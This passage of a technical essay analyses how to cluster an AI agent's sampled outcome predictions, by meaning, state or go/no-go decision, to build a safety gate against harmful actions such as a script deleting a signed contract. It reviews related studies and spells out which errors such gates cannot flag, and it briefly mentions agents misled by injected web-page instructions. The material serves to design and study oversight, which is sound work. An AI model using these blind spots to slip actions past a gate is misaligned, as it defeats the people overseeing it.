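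### The closest tested analogue: programs grouped by behaviour

These studies measure how accurate predicted states are, but do not show that disagreement among them reveals errors. The closest evidence on that comes from code generation, where researchers sample several programs for the same problem and group those that behave alike.

*Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* (Sharma and David, 2025) gives an example that shows why behaviour is a better basis than text for grouping programs. The problem is to count passengers over 60, where each passenger's age occupies the 12th and 13th characters of a string. One model wrote three correct programs with differently written loops. Another wrote three programs that differed only in which characters they read, and all three read the wrong ones. The wrong programs look more alike as text than the correct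 ones do, but grouping by behaviour puts the correct programs in one cluster, with an entropy of zero, and the wrong ones in three.

Bouchard and colleagues ran the largest of these tests, with 1,711 problems, five language models and three programming languages. For each problem, they took one main answer and ten further samples. They grouped the programs with Kuhn and colleagues' greedy algorithm, but replaced the NLI model with a language model that judged whether two programs would produce the same output for every valid input. They call the entropy of the resulting clusters functional entropy.

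The NLI model put all the programs into one cluster for more than 80% of the Python and SQL problems, so the entropy was usually zero whether the code was right or wrong. The table gives the range of AUROC across the five models. The NLI column covers both the entropy and a count of clusters.

| Language | Problems | NLI clusters | Functional entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 1,055 | 0.50–0.53, and 0.74 for one model | 0.83–0.86 |
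| Java | 386 | 0.48–0.56 | 0.63–0.70 |
| SQL | 270 | 0.47–0.58 | 0.67–0.84 |

Bouchard and colleagues also tried two simpler scores based on the same judge, the number of clusters and the share of samples that behave like the main answer. One of these three scores had the highest AUROC in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and language. The gain was smaller on Java, where a measure of similarity in the code's text and structure did better for one model.

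The NLI model's output was still informative, but the method lost much of that information by forcing each pair of programs into "same" or "different". When the researchers skipped the clustering and averaged the model's estimated probability that two programs do not contradict each other, AUROC was 0.70 to 0.71 on Python and 0.67 to 0.79 on SQL.

A gate could also save some computation. In most settings, the AUROC of the behaviour-based scores with five samples was within 0.01 to 0.02 of the AUROC with ten.

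### Three ways to compare behaviour

No general method can decide whether two arbitrary programs behave the same on every input, so each practical method is an approximation.

Sharma and David use symbolic execution, which runs a program with symbols instead of actual inputs. Each path through the program yields a condition on the input and a formula for the result, and two programs match if these agree. One comparison can cover infinitely many inputs, but the method follows paths only to a fixed depth and misses differences beyond it. It also puts every invalid program in its own cluster. Ten programs that all fail to run would therefore have maximum entropy. This is a useful warning about the code, but it doesn't reflect any difference in what the programs do.

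In *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation*, Wei, Dong and colleagues (2026) run every program on the same test inputs and use its list of outputs as its label. This is close to state equivalence, with the choice of tests in the role of f. Programs that differ only on untested inputs get the same label, just as states that differ only in variables f leaves out are grouped together.

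A language-model judge needs neither tests nor a safe place to run code, but it sometimes groups programs that behave differently and separates programs that behave the same. Bouchard and colleagues checked their judge's clusters by running the programs. In 93% to 97% of the clusters with more than one program, all the programs gave the same result. For SQL, "the same result" meant only that the queries all passed or all failed, so two queries that failed in different ways could still count as a match.

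Wrong splits were more common. The judge separated 10% to 18% of Python programs from others with identical test outputs. For SQL, it separated 42% to 45% of the correct queries from the largest group of correct queries. These figures are upper bounds, since programs that agree on a few tests may differ elsewhere. The researchers regard the errors as conservative because they make the model look less certain than it is. That is reasonable for ranking answers, and AUROC stayed high. But in a gate with a fixed threshold, the errors would cause false alarms, and Zhao and colleagues' experiments show how harmful over-cautious gating can be.

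Even a good comparison cannot reveal a mistake that every sample shares. Wei and colleagues sampled six programs per problem and looked at easy problems where at least three of the six were wrong. Five or six programs fell in the same wrong cluster on 31% of these problems for one model and 49% for another. When three programs came from each model, the figure fell to 6%, because the two models tended to make different mistakes.

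### Why predicted outcomes are harder to compare than programs

A program can be run on test inputs before anyone relies on it, but the only direct test of an outcome prediction is to take the action, in the real environment or a faithful copy, which would make the prediction unnecessary. Judging state equivalence therefore means comparing predicted states. The comparison can show that two predictions describe the same files, but not that either description is correct.

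Predictions can also be incomplete, whereas a working program produces a definite output on a given input. If a prediction doesn't specify a variable, it fits several states and s(y) is not fully determined. Of the three earlier sentences, V ("The script deletes the old logs") fits both the state described by D, which adds that the script deletes the signed contract, and the state described by K, which adds that it keeps the contract. There are several ways to handle this, and they give different clusters.

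A gate can treat anything a prediction leaves out as unchanged, as in the change lists of Liu and colleagues. V and K then describe the same state and D describes a different one, so V no longer matches two predictions that contradict each other. But leaving something out is weak evidence that it will not change. Many of the models Liu and colleagues tested returned an empty list on calls that should change five or more values.

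Another option is to treat "not stated" as a separate value, so that V, K and D form three clusters. If five samples match V, four match K and one matches D, the entropy is 0.94, compared with 0.33 when V and K count as the same. The entropy is higher because half the predictions do not cover the contract. However, harmless omissions also split clusters, much as they do under bidirectional entailment.

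A gate could instead match two predictions whenever at least one state fits both, but then V would again match both K and D, and the rule would lose the main advantage of using labels.

It is probably better to prevent the gaps. The gate can give the world model a form that lists every variable in f and allows "unknown" as an answer. All predictions then cover the same variables and can differ only in what they assert about them. However, a form cannot cover effects that its designer did not foresee, and a model that has to fill in every field may guess. With free text, a program or another model first has to extract the values, and an extraction error can create or hide a disagreement before f is applied.

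### State equivalence applied to the clean-up script

In the clean-up example, the predicted file listing serves as the state. This assumes that each listing covers every affected file, so any unlisted file stays where it was. Comparing full listings gives five clusters: samples 1, 2 and 3; samples 4, 5 and 6; sample 7; sample 8; and samples 9 and 10. The entropy is 1.50, close to the 1.56 from comparing the sentences by meaning.

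The totals are similar, but the clusters are different. Sample 3 now joins samples 1 and 2 because all three have the same listing, and samples 7 and 8 are now separate because their listings differ on the contract. Neither clustering is coarser, since each merges a pair that the other splits. If the comparison by meaning had included the listings, predictions with the same meaning would always have had the same state, and state equivalence would have been the coarser criterion.

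The next table shows how the entropy depends on f. For the first row, suppose each prediction also includes a different finish time for the script.

| Variables that f keeps | Clusters | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Full listing and finishing time | Ten single samples | 2.30 |
| Full listing | 1–3; 4–6; 7; 8; 9–10 | 1.50 |
| Files in the shared folder only | 1–3; 4–6; 7–8; 9–10 | 1.37 |
| Full listing without new files | 1–3 with 9–10; 4–6; 7; 8 | 1.17 |
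| Location of the contract only | 1–6 with 9–10; 7; 8 | 0.64 |

Dropping the finishing time removes only noise, and dropping new files removes a difference that this owner does not care about. Looking only at the shared folder lowers the entropy by less than dropping new files does, but it merges samples 7 and 8, the two predictions that the owner most needs to tell apart. How much the entropy falls therefore does not show whether f has lost something important.

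The last row keeps the variable that matters most to the owner, but it has the lowest entropy because in eight of the ten samples the contract stays where it is. If the gate held back actions with an entropy above 1.0, it would stop the script when f keeps the full listing and let it run when f keeps only the contract's location.

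## Same decision: grouping predictions by whether the action should go ahead

Choosing which variables to compare already requires some idea of what the owner cares about. Decision equivalence uses that idea directly. Two predictions count as the same if the answer to whether the action should go ahead is the same whichever of them is true.

Let u(o) be how good it is for the user to execute the action when outcome o is certain to follow, and let u₀ be how good it is to refuse. The verdict is

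d(o) = go if u(o) ≥ u₀, and no-go otherwise.

Predictions o and o′ are decision equivalent when d(o) = d(o′), where d(o) is the verdict on whether the action should go ahead if o were certain to happen. How to act on the whole spread of predictions is a separate question. The verdict also depends on what would happen if the action were refused. If a disk will fill up within the hour and take a web shop offline unless a clean-up script runs, losing a cache may be acceptable.

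Verdicts are labels, so this relation, like state equivalence, is transitive, and ten predictions need only ten verdicts.

With only two labels, the entropy can't exceed log 2, or 0.69, so a threshold of 1.0 would never hold back an action. For ten samples, the entropy has six possible values: 0, 0.33, 0.50, 0.61, 0.67 and 0.69, for zero to five samples in the minority. Setting a threshold therefore means choosing how many minority samples to allow. The entropy is also zero when all ten verdicts are no-go, so the gate has to check the verdicts themselves as well as the entropy.

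### When the decision is the coarser criterion

If the verdict depends only on variables that f keeps, two predictions with the same state always get the same verdict. Decision equivalence can then merge state clusters but never split them, so its entropy is never higher than that of the state clusters.

Niu and Zhang (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Pragmatic Information*, prove a similar result for messages. They group symbols by meaning, then group meanings by the receiver's best action. The entropy over actions is at most the entropy over meanings, because the meaning determines the action.

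Niu and Zhang's proof requires every group of symbols with the same meaning to have a single best action. In one of their examples, a car sees a green, yellow or red light with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and green and yellow share the meaning "Proceed with caution". The entropy over meanings is 0.33. If the car should stop at yellow, the entropy over actions is higher, at 0.67, because one meaning covers two actions. Niu and Zhang split such meanings until each part has one best action.

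Samples 7 and 8 of the clean-up script show the same problem, since they have the same sentence but different verdicts. Grouping by decision is therefore not coarser than grouping those sentences by meaning, though it is coarser than grouping the full file listings.

### Outcomes that are equally good

Two outcomes can lead to the same verdict without being equally good. The owner of the shared folder might prefer to keep the cache but still accept its loss to get the old logs cleared. A stricter criterion would group two outcomes only if the owner were indifferent between them, so that u(o) = u(o′).

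This criterion is harder to apply because someone must first decide which differences between outcomes can matter, and decision theorists disagree about how to do that. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, reviews the debate, starting from an example by the philosopher John Broome. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and Rome to mountaineering, but prefers mountaineering to staying at home. Under standard decision theory, such circular preferences are irrational. But Maurice has a reason for them, which is that staying at home is cowardly only if the alternative was mountaineering. If "home, as a coward" and "home, not as a coward" are separate outcomes, his preferences are no longer circular.

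But redescribing outcomes can remove any circle of preferences. Filipović imagines an investor, Herb, who prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, purely because of how he feels about each pairing. If "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" are separate outcomes, Herb's preferences become consistent too. With no limit on redescription, requiring preferences to be transitive rules out nothing.

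Broome proposes to distinguish two outcomes only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Filipović objects that this requires a separate theory of which preferences are rational, and that it is often unclear which ones are. If Maurice would feel silly turning down a trip to the mountains and then watching a documentary about them at home, it is hard to say whether that feeling makes staying at home a different outcome.

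James Dreier, another philosopher, would instead check whether Maurice's preferences stay consistent across hypothetical choices that Maurice could never face. Filipović replies that Herb could pass this test too. He suggests giving up the finer descriptions and accepting that rationality does not require transitivity in every domain.

Decision equivalence avoids part of this problem. The gate compares every outcome with the same alternative, refusing the action, so circular preferences among the outcomes don't affect the clusters. But the description of an outcome must still include anything that could change the verdict. For example, deleting a folder with the owner's permission leaves the same files as deleting it without asking, but some owners would accept only the first.

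### Outcomes that lead to the same next action

Outcomes can also be compared by what the agent would do next. In *Beyond State Consistency*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) call a world model functionally consistent with the real environment for a given agent if the agent would always choose its next action with the same probabilities from the predicted state as from the real one. This definition compares a prediction with reality, but the same test could compare two predictions.

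This test is stricter than decision equivalence in one respect, because even a small change in the probability of one action separates two predictions. However, two predictions that it groups together can still lead to different verdicts on whether the action should go ahead. For example, if an agent would report "Clean-up finished" whether the contract was in the trash or permanently gone, samples 7 and 8 would count as the same.

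Huang and colleagues could not observe the full set of probabilities for most agents, so they used a substitute. They took the next action, a, from a recorded run and asked how likely a fixed language model, the reference agent, would be to take it. Their score is

R = −|ℓ(a | predicted state) − ℓ(a | real state)|,

where ℓ is the average log-probability that the reference agent gives to each token of the action. R is zero when the action is equally likely in both states. A prediction that makes the right action look too easy loses as much as one that makes it look equally too hard.

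They tested this score on 100 recorded observations. They removed irrelevant content, such as products the agent did not need, from one altered version, and the target, such as the product the agent was about to click, from another, so that the next action no longer worked there. A useful score should be lower for the version without the target. The table puts the behavioural score, based on R, on a scale where higher means closer to the original.

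| Measure | Irrelevant content removed | Target removed |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore, a measure of similar meaning | 0.859 | 0.974 |
| Word overlap | 0.803 | 0.961 |
| GPT-4o comparing the two texts | 0.466 | 0.824 |
| Whether an agent chose the same action | 0.600 | 0.370 |
| Behavioural score | 0.763 | 0.100 |

The first three measures rank the versions in the wrong order because removing one product leaves most of the text intact, even if it was the only product that mattered. The behavioural measures rank them correctly, but they also depend on the agent's habits. For example, shuffling the original content lowered the behavioural score to 0.671.

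Huang and colleagues then used the score to train world models for WebShop, a simulated online shop. They had agents choose actions inside the world models and replayed those actions in WebShop itself. The table gives the share of tasks that an agent could complete when acting directly in WebShop and that still succeeded in the replay.

| Agent | Before behavioural training | After |
|---|---|---|
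| Qwen3-8B | 0.345 | 0.483 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.455 | 0.485 |
| GPT-4o | 0.760 | 0.840 |
| GPT-5 | 0.730 | 0.740 |

The world model's rate of exactly correct predictions barely changed, from 79.05% to 79.19%, so the improvement came from something else. The improvement is also based on few tasks, since Qwen3-8B completed only 29 of the 200 tasks in the real shop and its gain is a rise from 10 tasks to 14. The wider pattern is more convincing, because the share rose in 13 of 16 combinations of agent, world model and environment and stayed the same in the other three. However, each training set-up was run only once.

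Which predictions count as good enough also depends partly on the reference agent, whose behaviour the score uses. When Ministral-3-8B replaced Qwen3-8B as the reference agent, the Qwen3-8B shopping agent gained nothing and stayed at 0.345, while Qwen3-32B reached 0.576.

*Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* (Cai, Yang et al., 2026) applies a related idea to training. Before each action, the agent lists what it believes about the environment and which open questions could change its choice. Another model answers these questions from recorded runs, and the agent trains on the answers instead of on the next observation. After further training on the tasks, the smaller of the two agents completed 73.4% of WebShop tasks, compared with 67.2% when it had first learned to predict observations.

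A gate could use the first step by identifying which facts would change the verdict, such as whether anyone can restore the contract, before it samples any predictions.

### Predictors that already give a verdict

Some world models output a label that is close to a decision. *Describe-Then-Act* (Pappa, Romani and colleagues, 2026) presents DILLO, which checks a robot arm's planned movements. DILLO reads the robot controller's internal representation of the scene and the planned movement, writes a short description of what will happen, and ends with "Positive" or "Negative". "Negative" means the movement would stall, be erratic or lead towards failure.

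During training, a larger model labelled what each movement had done, using images from the simulator and the positions of objects. DILLO learned to give the same descriptions and verdicts without seeing the images. The larger of its two versions gave the right verdict 91.4% of the time on average over three MetaWorld tasks, and 81% to 93% of the time on the five sets of tasks in LIBERO, another robotics benchmark.

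At each step, the controller proposes five movements and the robot carries out one that DILLO labels Positive. On a task with a football, this filtering raised the success rate from 65% to 80%, or three more successes in 20 attempts. On LIBERO's largest set, with 90 tasks, success fell slightly, from 71.4% to 70.5%. When Pappa and colleagues varied how readily the system rejected movements on that set, moderate filtering raised success by 1.7% and heavier filtering lowered it by 4.4%.

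DILLO's verdict differs slightly from d, because a robot that stalls may do no harm and a movement that advances the task may knock over a glass. DILLO also never refuses outright, since the robot carries out one of the five movements even if all of them are Negative. This rule keeps the robot moving, but it would be a poor one for deleting files.

*MLE-World* (Ko, Wang and colleagues, 2026) predicts what will happen when an AI agent runs a machine-learning program. Its model first outputs one token that stands for either a type of error or a run with no error, then writes the terminal output. The probability of the no-error token gives the chance of a clean run directly, so there is no need to sample ten predictions and count how many are error-free.

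On 1,700 new programs, the model predicted the error type correctly 86.4% of the time and the terminal output 77.9% of the time. Its predictions were more accurate when it gave the first token a higher probability. Timeouts were the hardest to predict because the code doesn't directly show how long a program will take. On three tasks left out of training, accuracy on the terminal output was only 53.3%, so a gate may be less accurate when it has to judge unfamiliar tools.

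Ko and colleagues use different confidence thresholds for predicted success and predicted failure. A failed program usually stops within seconds, so the agent loses little time by running it to see the real error. A successful one may train for hours, so the agent accepts a less certain prediction instead of running it. This saved 30% to 40% of running time while broadly maintaining the quality of the agent's work.

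Their gate runs the program when the prediction is uncertain, which is sensible if the only downside is the time it takes. A gate for irreversible actions has to hold the action back instead. A script can also run without errors and still do something unacceptable, such as permanently deleting a contract.

DILLO and MLE-World show that models can learn to predict coarse labels. Each makes only one prediction per candidate action, so neither tests whether disagreement among repeated verdicts reveals mistakes.

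### Written rules as the source of the verdict

The most transparent way to get a verdict is to apply written rules to the predicted state, such as a rule forbidding any payment that takes an account below zero. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) takes this approach, defining failure by real outcomes, such as a user's bank balance, instead of by the words in the agent's output. *ProbGuard* (2025) also describes the agent and its environment with a set of variables, and argues that formal safety constraints should be a basic part of agent software.

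Once a program has the predicted values, it always gives the same state the same verdict. But its rules cover only what their writers thought of. If a gate treats "no rule broken" as "go", it will approve any harm the rules do not mention. A broad rule such as "never delete a file" fills some of these gaps, but it would also block every useful clean-up.

When a program cannot easily check an outcome, a language model can apply the rules instead, as in SafePred. Zhao and colleagues tested predictors that return a label for whether the outcome is risky, a list of broken rules and a written reason. The list is worth keeping because it can show differences that the decision hides. If five predictions are of a leaked password and five are of a deleted database, all ten lead to no-go and the decision entropy is zero, but a person reviewing the action would want to know that the predictions are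 split between two outcomes.

### A language model as the judge

A language-model judge can work without a complete set of rules. It takes the user's request, the proposed action and one predicted outcome as input, and outputs a verdict. It can take a signed contract into account even if nobody wrote a rule about contracts.

The judge needs information about what the user is trying to do. When Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the two versions of each observation without giving it the agent's next action, it preferred the version with the target missing. They found that giving a judge the action can partly correct this preference.

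A harder problem arises when the judge and the world model miss the same consequence. When the agent changes a computer's base version of Python, for example, both models may fail to account for other services that depend on the old version. The world model may then predict ten times that the version will change, and the judge may approve the change ten times. The entropy is zero, and the prediction is true but omits the effect on those services. A judge from a different model family may help, since Wei and colleagues found that two models tended to make different mistakes when writing code. It will not help if the judge and the world model lack the same information about the computer.

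Judges can also be inconsistent, so identical predictions may get different verdicts. A gate can reduce false disagreement by grouping predictions by state first and judging each distinct state once. The clean-up script would then need five verdicts instead of ten. But one wrong verdict would apply to every sample in that group.

A separate judge also adds calls to a process that, as *DreamGuard* (2026) notes, can already be expensive for each action.

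### The agent's own policy as the judge

The gate could also show the agent a predicted outcome and check whether the agent still chooses the action. This needs no extra model or rules, but it is probably the weakest of the three options.

When an agent changes its action after a warning, that is weak evidence that the predicted outcome was unacceptable, because agents often respond to a warning without using its content. Zhao and colleagues let agents consult predictions and decide for themselves what to do. On office-style digital tasks, the agents changed their actions in 88% to 95% of the cases measured, but safety improved in at most 20%.

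The agent may also choose different actions in the same state. When Huang and colleagues gave the agent two unaltered copies of the same observation, it chose the same action only 74% of the time. If a gate used those choices as verdicts, some of the disagreement between verdicts would come from the agent rather than from the predictions.

An agent that is following a malicious instruction hidden in a web page may judge the harmful outcome to be a success. Its verdict on whether the action should go ahead then provides little protection.

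*Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (2026) measures a similar-sounding entropy over groups of decisions made by agents that operate phones, but it groups the agent's own actions rather than predicted outcomes. An agent that chose the same button every time would have low entropy on this measure, even if it didn't know what the button does.

### Predictions too vague for a verdict

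Some predictions contain too little information for either verdict. The sentence in samples 7 and 8, for example, leaves out whether anyone can restore the contract.

A third label, "unclear", covers these cases. The gate can apply it as follows:

- go, if every plausible outcome that fits the prediction leads to go;
- no-go, if every such outcome leads to no-go;
- unclear, if some lead to go and others to no-go.

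This rule ignores missing details that would not affect the decision, unlike a state comparison that gives every missing value its own label. For example, a prediction that does not mention disk space can still get a clear verdict if disk space is irrelevant. The word "plausible" is important because almost any sentence is compatible with some disaster it does not mention.

With three labels, the maximum entropy rises to log 3, or 1.10. But ten predictions that are all labelled "unclear" still have an entropy of zero. The gate should respond to "unclear" by sending the world model a more specific question or referring the action to a person, even when every sample has that label.

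### Decision equivalence applied to the clean-up script

Only sample 8 leads to a no-go decision, so the entropy is 0.33, compared with 1.50 when the predictions are grouped by full file listing and 1.56 when they are grouped by sentence meaning.

Most of that drop comes from merging differences that this owner does not care about, such as the cache and the new report. Samples 7 and 8 correctly remain separate. But the entropy is now low enough that a gate with a threshold of 0.4 would let the script run, even though the contract is permanently lost in one prediction in ten.

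If the judge had only the sentences, samples 7 and 8 would both be unclear, the other eight would still be go, and the entropy would be 0.50. The next table shows the results when the gate has the full listings but uses a different rule for the verdict.

| Reason to refuse the script | No-go samples | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| The contract is permanently gone | 8 | 0.33 |
| The contract leaves the shared folder | 7, 8 | 0.50 |
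| The script removes anything except old logs | 4–8 | 0.69 |
| The script removes any file | All ten | 0 |
| The script stops with an error | None | 0 |

The last row assumes that the script runs without an error in every prediction. The last two rules both give an entropy of zero, but one always blocks the script and the other always approves it, including when the contract is permanently gone.

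## Which wrong predictions each criterion can and cannot flag

Semantic entropy can flag a wrong prediction only if the samples disagree and the criterion puts the disagreeing samples in different clusters. The criterion therefore determines which errors a gate can catch. Grouping the ten clean-up predictions by decision instead of by file listing removed most of the entropy, and the chain rule for entropy shows exactly what was lost.

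### How much entropy a merge removes

Take a fine clustering and a coarser one that only merges its clusters. Let qⱼ be the share of all samples in coarse cluster j. Within that cluster, let rₖ be the share of its samples that belong to fine cluster k. Fine cluster k then contains a share pₖ = qⱼrₖ of all samples, and log pₖ = log qⱼ + log rₖ. Substituting this into H(fine) = −Σ pₖ log pₖ, and using the fact that the rₖ inside each coarse cluster add up to one, gives

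H(fine) = −Σ qⱼ log qⱼ + Σ qⱼ (−Σ rₖ log rₖ).

The first term is the entropy of the coarse clusters. The second is the average entropy inside them, with larger clusters counting for more. In short,

H(fine) = H(coarse) + H(fine given coarse).

The last term is never negative, so merging clusters never raises the entropy. A merge removes exactly the disagreement inside the merged clusters.

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2, and an even split between two clusters has an entropy of 1 bit. Dividing the earlier natural-log values for the clean-up script by 0.693 converts them to bits.

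| Criterion | Samples in each cluster | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of the sentence | 2, 1, 3, 2, 2 | 2.25 |
| State (full file listing) | 3, 3, 1, 1, 2 | 2.17 |
| Decision | 9, 1 | 0.47 |

The nine samples that lead to "go" contain four different file listings, in groups of 3, 3, 1 and 2, with an entropy of 1.89 bits. These samples are 0.9 of the total, so they contribute 1.70 bits. The single no-go sample adds nothing to this figure because a group of one has zero entropy. By the chain rule, the state entropy is the entropy of the go/no-go decision plus this contribution, or 0.47 + 1.70 = 2.17 bits. Almost four fifths of the state entropy therefore comes from differences among outcomes that the owner would accept.

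### Which of the criteria are nested

The calculation works because the owner's verdict depends only on the file listing, which makes decision a coarser criterion than state. It would fail if the verdict depended on a variable that f, the function that selects the variables to compare, leaves out. For example, if f left out the finishing time and the owner would refuse a script that is still running when the office opens, two predictions with the same state could get different verdicts.

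Meaning clusters do not nest with state or decision clusters, because they split samples 1 to 3 but keep samples 7 and 8 together. A more general form of the chain rule covers such cases. For any two clusterings A and B, the combined clustering that separates two samples exactly when A or B does has entropy H(A) + H(B given A). Combining meaning with decision gives six clusters and 2.45 bits, which is 2.25 + 0.20. The extra 0.20 bits come from the disagreement between samples 7 and 8 about whether the contract can be restored. Meaning entropy does not include this disagreement, so no threshold on meaning entropy can detect it.

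### Signal, noise and thresholds

If sample 8 had also predicted that the contract would end up in the trash, every prediction would be acceptable to the owner, so the decision entropy would fall from 0.47 to 0. The state entropy would fall only from 2.17 to 1.97, and the meaning entropy would stay at 2.25 because the sentence is unchanged.

If sample 3 in this safe set also predicted a new empty folder, another harmless difference, the state clusters would have 2, 1, 3, 2 and 2 samples and an entropy of 2.25 bits. That is higher than the 2.17 bits of the original set, which includes a prediction that the contract is permanently gone, so no threshold on state entropy could stop the original script and let the safe one run.

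H(state given decision) could be indirect evidence of errors that matter to this owner, even though none of it concerns an outcome worth refusing. If a world model's predictions disagree about whether a script deletes a cache, it may model the script poorly, and its predictions about the contract may be wrong too.

A test on a different problem suggests that such indirect evidence exists but is weak. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, measured the disagreement among a small language model's answers to 250 school mathematics problems. The resulting entropy predicted the small model's own errors with an AUROC of 0.871, and those of a larger model, whose answers it never used, with an AUROC of 0.639. A simple measure of each problem's difficulty scored 0.633 on the larger model, so the entropy probably reflected little more than that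 hard problems are hard for both models. Disagreement about harmless details might predict decision errors in the same indirect way.

Some evidence of how large the removed term can be comes from agents' choices of actions, not their predictions of outcomes. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, trained agents on eight simple video games. Each game offers 15 actions, but only 4 to 11 of them have distinct effects. Choices among actions with identical effects accounted for 32% to 66% of the entropy in the agents' choices. This share is H(fine given coarse) divided by H(fine).

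A threshold on the raw entropy flagged six of the eight games as cases where the agent might not have settled on a policy. Keshari then merged equivalent actions in each situation and set the threshold at the same fraction of the new maximum entropy, and only two games were still flagged. In Miner, one of the games no longer flagged, the agent scored about five times as much as random play on levels it had not trained on, so the raw entropy had been a poor guide to its competence.

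Merging lowered the agent's score in five games and did not significantly improve it in any when the agent picked the group of equivalent actions with the highest total probability instead of the single most probable action. One possible reason is that Keshari identified the groups during random play, and some of the merged actions may differ in situations that only a trained agent reaches. An f that works for a test folder could fail on a production server for the same reason.

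Each criterion therefore needs its own threshold, and rescaling by the maximum entropy is not enough. Ten samples can reach 3.32 bits when grouped by meaning or state, but only 1 bit when grouped into two verdicts. After dividing by these maxima, the original clean-up set scores 0.65 by state and 0.47 by decision. The safe set, in which sample 8 also predicts the trash, scores 0.59 by state and 0 by decision. The amount of harmless disagreement depends on how much detail the predictions contain, which varies between kinds of action.

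A more practical approach is to choose a false-alarm rate and set the threshold to match. The gate's designers can run it on actions whose outcomes are known to be acceptable, then set the threshold at the entropy that only, say, 5% of them exceed. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, compare error detectors this way, at false-alarm rates from 1% to 15%, and stress that thresholds need calibration on representative data. With ten samples and two verdicts, decision entropy has only six possible values, so its false-alarm rate can change only in steps.

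### Five kinds of error

The table shows whether each kind of error raises the entropy. It assumes that the clustering itself makes no mistakes.

| Error | Meaning | State | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some samples get a harmless detail wrong | Yes, if the texts mention it | Yes, if f keeps it | No |
| Some samples get the verdict wrong | Only if the texts differ | Yes, if f keeps what the verdict depends on | Yes |
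| Every sample has the right verdict, but for different wrong reasons | Yes, if the texts give the reasons | Yes, if f keeps the reasons | No |
| Every sample omits the same consequence | No | No | No |
| Every sample repeats the same wrong outcome | No | No | No |

While building their system, Pishehvar and colleagues asked for the capital of Australia, and several samples correctly named Canberra but added invented history or statistics. Under bidirectional entailment, the entropy reached its maximum even though nearly all the samples agreed on the answer. This is a useful warning for someone checking facts, since the additions were false, but a false alarm for a gate that only needs the city's name. The researchers removed the false alarm by extracting the short answer before clustering.

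Decision entropy is most useful for flagging an error that reverses the decision, but it does not show which predictions are wrong. Nine of the ten predictions lead to the wrong verdict if the script will permanently delete the contract, and only sample 8 does if it will not. The entropy is 0.47 bits in both cases. A gate that settled the disagreement by majority vote would run the script either way, so the entropy helps only if it makes the gate stop or ask.

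**Wrong predictions can still lead to the right decision.** Suppose an agent proposes a payment, and the user doesn't want it to attempt payments that are bound to fail. Five predictions say that the bank will reject the payment for lack of funds, and five say that the recipient's account is closed. The payment actually exceeds a daily limit, so all ten predictions are wrong about the cause but correctly lead to no-go. The decision entropy is zero, while the state entropy is 1 bit if f records the reason for the rejection. The error doesn't matter if the gate only has to block this payment, but a person using the predictions to repair the plan would try to fix the wrong problem.

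Real predictions contain similar errors. Ko and colleagues tested their model on 86 programs that crashed because they looked up a name that did not exist in the data. The model predicted the error type correctly for 80.2% of these programs and the terminal output for 69.0%. So for at least 11% of the programs, it predicted the right error type but the wrong terminal output.

**No criterion can directly flag a consequence that every sample omits.** If an agent changes a computer's base version of Python and none of the ten predictions mentions the services that depend on the old version, the samples cannot disagree about those services. A finer criterion might still stop the action because the samples disagree about something else, such as how long the change takes, but this would be luck or the weak indirect evidence described above.

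### Errors that the model repeats in every sample

A self-consistent error is a wrong prediction that the model repeats in every sample. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much such errors limit the detection of wrong answers. For each question, they took the model's answer with random sampling switched off and drew 15 more at a temperature of 0.5. They classed a wrong original answer as a self-consistent error if all 16 answers entailed one another, and as an inconsistent error otherwise.

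They then built a test set for each kind of error, with the same number of errors in each and the same number of correct answers for comparison. Across four models and two collections of science and trivia questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors and 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones.

Under this definition, results should be at or below 0.5, because a self-consistent error has zero entropy and a correct answer can at best tie with it. Correct answers that vary a little score higher, so they look more suspicious than the errors. The two results slightly above 0.5 suggest that the scoring did not reproduce every cluster exactly.

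Tan and colleagues compared nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. As models grew, the number of inconsistent errors fell sharply, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of the errors in larger models, and disagreement among a model's own answers cannot reveal them.

Whether an error is self-consistent also depends on the criterion. If samples agree on the state, and the verdict depends only on that state, they must also agree on the decision, but they can agree on the decision while predicting different states. In the version of the clean-up example where sample 8 also predicts the trash, all ten predictions lead to "go", which is wrong if the script actually deletes the contract permanently. The decision entropy is zero, so a gate that uses it would run the script, while the state entropy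 is 1.97 bits, so a gate with a state threshold of 1 bit would hold it back. I think this is the best argument against relying on decision clusters alone, because merging outcomes that seem equally acceptable also merges different wrong predictions.

Pawar and colleagues provide evidence that clustering can make answers appear unanimous. They sampled 10 or 20 answers per question and grouped them by embedding similarity. Among questions that a model got wrong, the share whose answers all fell into one cluster ranged from 39% on a set of ambiguous questions to 99% on questions about invented financial summaries. With GPT-5.4, semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.48 to 0.62 across seven datasets.

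But some of these answers did differ. Two texts that differ by one digit or name are so similar that they end up in the same cluster. On the financial summaries, a score that used the same similarities without forcing the answers into clusters reached an AUROC of 0.750 with GPT-5.4, compared with 0.492 for semantic entropy. On amounts read from handwritten cheques, it reached 0.774, compared with 0.500. The gain depended on the model. With GPT-4.1-mini, the same score reached only 0.468 on the summaries and 0.581 on the cheques.

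With other repeated errors, the samples are identical, so no criterion can separate them. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that all ten samples were identical for about 12% of the wrong answers LLaMA3-8B-Instruct gave on a reading-comprehension test.

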